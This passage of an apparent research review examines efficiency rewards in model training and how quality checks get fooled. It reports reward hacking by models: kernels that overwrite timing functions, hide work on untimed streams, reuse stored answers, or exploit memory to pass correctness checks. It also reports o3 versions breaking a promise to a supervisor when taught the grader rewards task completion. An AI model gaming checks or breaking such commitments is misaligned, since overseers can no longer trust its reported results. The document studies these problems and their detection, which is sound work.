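The table shows averages over four mathematics benchmarks for two models with 1.5 billion parameters. The budget was 2,000 tokens for DeepScaleR and 1,500 for DeepSeek.

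| Training | DeepScaleR accuracy | Tokens | DeepSeek accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 5,176 | 46.7% | 9,940 |
| Correctness only | 48.4% | 3,484 | 44.5% | 4,892 |
| Fixed weight (Arora and Zanette) | 47.2% | 3,277 | 43.6% | 4,382 |
| Cap lowered in rounds (ThinkPrune) | 49.7% | 2,819 | 43.9% | 3,015 |
| Self-adjusting weight (LACONIC) | 50.3% | 2,462 | 44.6% | 2,914 |

LACONIC was more accurate than the method with a fixed weight and used fewer tokens. However, the two rewards also measure length differently, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of adjusting the weight.

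This method holds length steady and lets quality vary. When Liu and colleagues cut DeepScaleR's budget from 2,000 tokens to 1,000, accuracy fell from 50.3% to 47.1%. The limit also applies only to the mix of problems used in training. Answers to AIME problems averaged 3,976 tokens even with the 2,000-token budget.

### Replacing the price with a switch

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization*, start from a quality floor. They write down the gradual price update, then abandon it because it needs carefully tuned learning rates and many steps to settle. Their method, PALU, uses a switch for each question:

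- If at least 80% of the last round's answers were correct, the question's length limit falls. The reduction is the gap between the longest correct answer and a chosen quantile, such as the median. If these are 6,000 and 4,000 tokens, a limit of 6,000 falls to 4,000.
- Otherwise, the limit returns to its maximum of 16,000 tokens.

Because each question has its own floor, success on easy questions can't make up for failure on hard ones. On five benchmarks, PALU raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 48.6% to 56.2% and cut its answers from 10,280 tokens to 3,537. Some of the accuracy gain probably came from ordinary training on correctness. Gao and colleagues don't compare the switch with a gradual penalty in their main experiments.

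Wang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Token Compression for Efficient Video Understanding through Reinforcement Learning*, also replace the price with a rule. Their system, SCORE, discards parts of a video before a language model processes it. For each training video, it tries 16 selections and measures how well the model predicts a reference description from each one. A selection passes if its prediction error is at most 2% above the error with the full video. If m is the margin by which a selection passes or fails, and s is the share of tokens it discards, its advantage is

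$$A = \begin{cases} m\,\dfrac{s-\bar s}{\sigma_s} & \text{if } m > 0 \\ m\,s & \text{if } m \le 0 \end{cases}$$

where s̄ and σ_s are the mean and standard deviation of s among the passing selections. Suppose two selections pass with margins of 0.02 and 0.01 and discard 60% and 80% of the tokens. Their advantages are −0.02 and 0.01, so training favours the smaller selection. A third that discards 90% and fails by 0.08 gets −0.072. Because the advantage shrinks to zero at the boundary, a tiny change in quality can't cause the large jump that an ordinary hard gate can.

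With 10% of the video tokens, a Qwen model averaged 57.0 on three benchmarks, compared with 57.3 with all the tokens, and processed its input 16 times faster. A LLaVA model's score on one benchmark fell from 60.7 to 57.6. After training, the user chooses what share of tokens to keep, so nothing enforces the quality limit. The main experiments also don't test SCORE without its split formula.

### Self-adjusting weights and hard gates

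None of these studies compares a self-adjusting weight with a fixed hard gate on quality, with everything else held the same. The closest comparison is between LACONIC and ThinkPrune, which sets a hard limit on length rather than quality. LACONIC scored 0.6 and 0.8 points higher with somewhat shorter answers, but score differences that small could be noise.

The two methods can also work together, since a gate applies to single outputs and the adjustable weight controls the average. In the earlier example of short and long attempts, if the target were 80% average success, λ would decrease whenever the success rate was below the target. It would settle around 0.2, where both kinds of attempt receive the same average reward.

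## What if the quality check can be fooled?

A quality floor protects only what its checker measures. Under a hard gate, an output that fails the check gets no reward, and the passing output that uses the fewest resources gets the most. Work that improves an output without changing the checker's verdict uses resources but brings no reward, so training discourages it. If a bad output passes and uses fewer resources than a good one, training favours the bad one, even without deliberate cheating.

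An ordinary gap in a test suite is enough to fool a quality check. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) examined a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. The compiler passes all of the more than 900 programs in the test suite that guided its development, but it also accepts invalid programs, such as one that gives three arguments to a function that takes two. The suite contains only valid programs, so it never tests whether the compiler rejects invalid ones. With a penalty for resource use, leaving out the error checks would have raised the reward. Similarly, a check that measured only fluency would have approved many of the ungrounded queries that the ungated version of RecGPT-Mobile wrote.

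### The weight at which cheating pays

Suppose a judge wrongly passes 10% of cheap bad outputs. A passing output earns 1 − λC and a failing one earns 0. A cheap bad output costs 0.1, while an honest attempt costs 0.4 and passes 90% of the time. The expected rewards are

$$0.10\,(1-0.1\lambda) = 0.10-0.01\lambda \quad \text{and} \quad 0.90\,(1-0.4\lambda) = 0.90-0.36\lambda$$

Honest work and cheating earn the same reward when 0.80 = 0.35λ, so cheating earns more once λ exceeds about 2.3. At that weight, an honest output that passes still earns about 0.09. The model can therefore do better by cheating even when the reward satisfies the rule that every pass must earn more than every failure.

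If cheap bad outputs pass with probability f and honest attempts with probability p, the switching point is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{p-f}{0.4\,p-0.1\,f}$$

In this table, "any" means that cheating pays at every positive weight on cost:

| Cheap bad outputs that pass | Honest attempts pass 90% | Honest attempts pass 50% | Honest attempts pass 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.29 | 2.11 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 1.82 | 1.18 | any |
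| 50% | 1.29 | any | any |
| 80% | 0.36 | any | any |

The risk is greatest on hard tasks, because honest work often fails on them too. The false-pass rate can also rise during training. The 10% is an average over bad outputs the model wrote before training, and it would stay the same if the judge's errors were random. But if the judge tends to pass bad answers that end with a confident summary, the model can learn to write that summary every time. Once this trick passes as often as honest work, any positive weight on efficiency favours it. Under GRPO, even a tiny weight then has its full effect in groups where every output passes.

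### A repeated sign that the quality scores missed

In *DiffusionRVGE*, Wang and Pang trained an image generator that exploited a weakness of this kind. When the quality floor was loose from the start, the generator settled on a cartoon signboard template, while PickScore, one of the three scores behind the floor, stayed at the original model's level. Each score rates one image at a time, so none can detect that images for different prompts look alike.

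Wang and Pang measured the repetition by shrinking each image to an 8-by-8 grid of brightness values and calculating how strongly the grids correlated across prompts. The original model scored 0.05, and a completely fixed layout would score close to 1. Two versions trained on text accuracy alone scored 0.93 and 0.52 after 40 updates. The version with a floor that loosened in stages preserved the requested scenes but still scored 0.51 because its images shared a central sign.

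Three other quality scores, not used in the reward, were about the same for that version as for the original model or slightly higher. These scores are also calculated for each image separately, so they confirm that the pictures looked good but can't rule out repetition.

### Programs rewarded for speed

The clearest documented cases of fooled quality checks are in code optimisation. The usual task is to speed up a GPU kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor, without changing its results. Correctness is the quality floor, and running time is the measure of efficiency.

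In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models propose kernels and an evolutionary search builds on the fastest ones. Outside analysts could not reproduce the claimed speed-ups. Hackster's report *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's admission that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which sometimes let it avoid the correctness check.

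Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a common exploit of this type. The test runs the reference program, then the new kernel. A kernel that computes nothing can pass because the memory it requests for its output may be the block that still holds the reference answer. The checker then compares the reference answer with itself. The test harness in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) prevents this by keeping that block reserved for the reference answer until the comparison is over.

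Sakana's researchers later measured how much such loopholes could distort results. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) report that a new optimiser achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, but only 1.49 times when they excluded tasks with known loopholes. A few fake speed-ups could explain the whole difference, since some reached 120 times and three that large among 200 tasks would be enough.

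Two sets of experiments from 2026 give rates. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark from Nvidia, rejected 589 submissions from their own optimising agents, or 14.5%, as exploits. The most common were:

| Exploit | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Calculating with less numerical precision than the task required | 259 |
| Overwriting the functions that measure time | 134 |
| Moving work to a parallel stream that the timer did not record | 100 |
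| Saving the answer during the correctness check and returning it during timing | 67 |

These are only the exploits that the checks caught. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports apparent speed-ups of more than 1,000 times from kernels that could return stored outputs after the first run instead of recomputing them.

The other, much higher rate comes from *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include in an appendix. Agents optimised 43 kernels for speed in isolation, and the researchers then put each kernel into a full model and measured training speed. In 73.8% of cases, the kernel improved in isolation but brought no gain in the full model. The study counts all of these as reward hacking, a broad definition that would include a genuinely faster kernel if the operation it sped up was too small to affect the total. The gap between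 apparent and real success also grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 optimisation steps to 57.8 after 100.

### What stricter tests changed

Reinforcement learning can make an occasional exploit frequent. *Kevin* (2025), which describes training models to write kernels, explains that when a model can't yet write a correct kernel, the hacked ones may be the only ones in the group that earn any reward. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards then reinforces them disproportionately. Small models often copied the reference program or called it from their own code. The researchers moved to a stronger model with 32 billion parameters, which had a better chance of earning reward without hacking.

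The stronger model found a subtler shortcut. When asked to combine several operations into one fast kernel, it rewrote the trivial ones and left the expensive ones to the standard library. The developers then gave zero reward to any answer that called the library's operators. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists similar tricks, including kernels that the program never calls or whose results it ignores.

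Checks for such tricks make it harder to pass but don't guarantee useful work. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) added them to its training environment but also identified a separate problem, "lazy optimization", in which the model writes kernels that give no meaningful speed-up. It therefore also changed the training objective to favour real speed gains.

Stricter tests can also reject legitimate programs. Lin and colleagues banned parallel streams to stop agents from hiding work on them, although some legitimate programs use them. The researchers accept this because the large kernels they care about rarely benefit from parallel streams.

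### Paying for what is easy to measure

Economists have studied the same problem in employment. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, consider a worker who divides effort between two tasks, one of which the employer can measure more accurately. If effort on one task makes effort on the other harder, tying pay strongly to the well-measured task draws effort away from the poorly measured one. For example, teachers paid by test scores may neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking.

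Token counts are exact, while a checker measures quality only in part. In the simplest version of the theory, the employer can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all. Applied to efficiency rewards, the best weight on cost is

$$\lambda = v - s\,w$$

where v is the true value of a unit of effort on savings, s is the amount of unmeasured quality effort it displaces, and w is the value of a unit of that quality effort. If v is 1, s is 0.5 and w is 1.2, the best weight is 0.4.

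The weight on resource use should therefore be lower than the resource's actual price whenever saving the resource reduces quality that the checker can't measure. If the lost quality is worth more than the saving, the developer should not reward the saving at all. With a better checker, the developer can use a larger weight because less quality goes unmeasured.

The comparison with a worker is imperfect. In the theory, the worker puts some effort into the unmeasured task without being paid for it. The closest equivalent in a language model is the habits it learned in earlier training, which further training can erode. Holmström and Milgrom also recommend weaker pay when a measure is noisy, because workers dislike risk. A training algorithm maximises average reward, so random errors by a judge are less of a reason to weaken the reward than errors the model can learn to cause.

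### Does training teach a model to follow its grader?

A model might learn one trick, such as skipping difficult tests, or it might learn the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for the general strategy in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points in a training run that included no safety training.

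They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style while users prefer the alternative, and the other learned the reverse. The difference in style between the copies shows whose preference the model follows. Some comparisons replaced users with OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law.

On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more strongly than early ones. Their behavior changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

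The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives figures for a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a particular editing tool, then face a task that required it. This table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
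| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. Højmark and colleagues also tested a copy of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for this copy and 33 for the original model.

These experiments did not penalise resource use, and the trend comes from a single training run. They still matter for quality floors, because a model that tracks its grader may find new gaps in a checker faster than one that finds them only by chance. Passing the checker would also be weaker evidence that the model does good work when it expects no checking.

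### Hidden tests and separate checks

Hidden tests are good at revealing the problem. SpecBench gives agents visible tests of individual features and withholds tests that combine those features. Every agent scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden ones varied widely. The gap between visible and hidden scores tended to be larger for bigger programs, with its 90th percentile rising by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size. One agent submitted a 2,900-line program as a compiler, but it had only memorised the test inputs.

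A small gap doesn't prove quality, because a program that fails every test in both sets has no gap. If the results of hidden tests feed into the reward, those tests lose their independence, because training can gradually fit the model to them even if it never reads them. A developer therefore needs some tests that affect neither the reward nor the choice of which model to keep.

Selecting agents with a different signal from the one they optimise while working may also reduce cheating. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) did this, and successive agents cheated less on kernel tasks, which had played no part in the selection. The experiment does not identify which changes caused the improvement.

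Requiring an output to pass several checks helps if their errors are independent. In the earlier example, suppose honest attempts pass the first check 15% of the time. A second check then passes 10% of the bad outputs that fooled the first and 90% of the honest outputs that passed it. The weight at which cheating earns more reward than honest work rises from 1.00 to 2.36. If the same trick fools both checks, the second adds no protection.

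The checks must also cover different aspects of quality, and an output has to pass each one. Wang and Pang added their three picture scores, so a high value on one could offset a low value on another. The ungated model in *H²R* often earned good reasoning scores for wrong answers, which shows why a reasoning judge can't replace a correctness check.

### Rules, judges and audits

Li and Shi warn, citing earlier research, that a model eventually fools a learned critic, another model trained to judge its progress. A learned judge of whether an agent followed the rules can be fooled in the same way. Li and Shi recommend a fixed program that penalises specific forbidden actions, such as repeating a request that someone has just refused. In simulated administration and customer-service tasks, agents rewarded only for results broke such rules in nearly every run. With the penalties and matching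 credits for compliance, almost no runs had violations, and success rates remained high.

Fixed programs can be fooled too, and most of the kernel exploits fooled this kind of checker. Lin and colleagues added a model judge because agents could disguise exploits in ways that their runtime checks might miss. A judge can be a useful extra check even if it isn't accurate enough to use alone. Lange and colleagues tuned three judges to spot different kinds of faulty kernel, and their accuracy ranged from 73% to 82% on sets of 30. If a judge with 80% accuracy has the same error rate on good and bad kernels, it passes a fifth of the bad ones, twice the rate in the worked example.

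Taking several votes from one judge can reduce random errors but not errors the judge makes consistently. The post *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes a detector that takes a majority vote of GPT-5's assessments. Asking an agent to criticise its own work is less dependable. In the kernel study, this lowered the hacking rate by 17 to 19 points in some settings, but it did not consistently help on a second benchmark and sometimes made matters worse.

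Hiding the length from a judge, as the RecGPT-Mobile team did, solves a narrower problem, because a bad answer can still look good. None of the system's six training arms used a judge that could see the length, so comparing them does not show how much hiding it helped.

Human audits can find exploits that nobody anticipated. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a model whose score on a coding benchmark jumped by 20% over a weekend. Other benchmarks did not show a similar jump, so staff suspected an exploit and soon found one. An exploit in efficiency training may leave no such clue, because falling resource use with a steady pass rate is also what the developer hopes to see.

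Lin and colleagues calculate a theoretical minimum running time for kernels and investigate any result that beats it. Most language tasks have no known minimum number of tokens to check against. Random audits can miss rare exploits. If 1% of passing outputs are bad, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no bad ones, and a sample of 300 has a 5% chance. Auditors can improve their odds by also examining the passing outputs that used the fewest resources, because a penalty on resource use should concentrate cheating there.

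### Weaker pressure on cost

Lowering λ reduces the reward for cheating, and the calculation above shows when that is enough. If honest attempts pass 50% of the time and bad outputs that use few resources pass 30% of the time, honest work earns more reward on average at any λ below 1.18. If the two pass equally often, no positive λ is safe, and the developer has to repair the checker or remove the penalty on resource use.

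None of these experiments measured how often the model cheated at different weights on efficiency. The closest evidence is that the gap between apparent and real speed-ups was larger after 100 steps than after 10, which suggests that stopping earlier may also help. A developer who chooses a small weight also has to keep GRPO from cancelling its effect, for example by normalising quality and efficiency separately.
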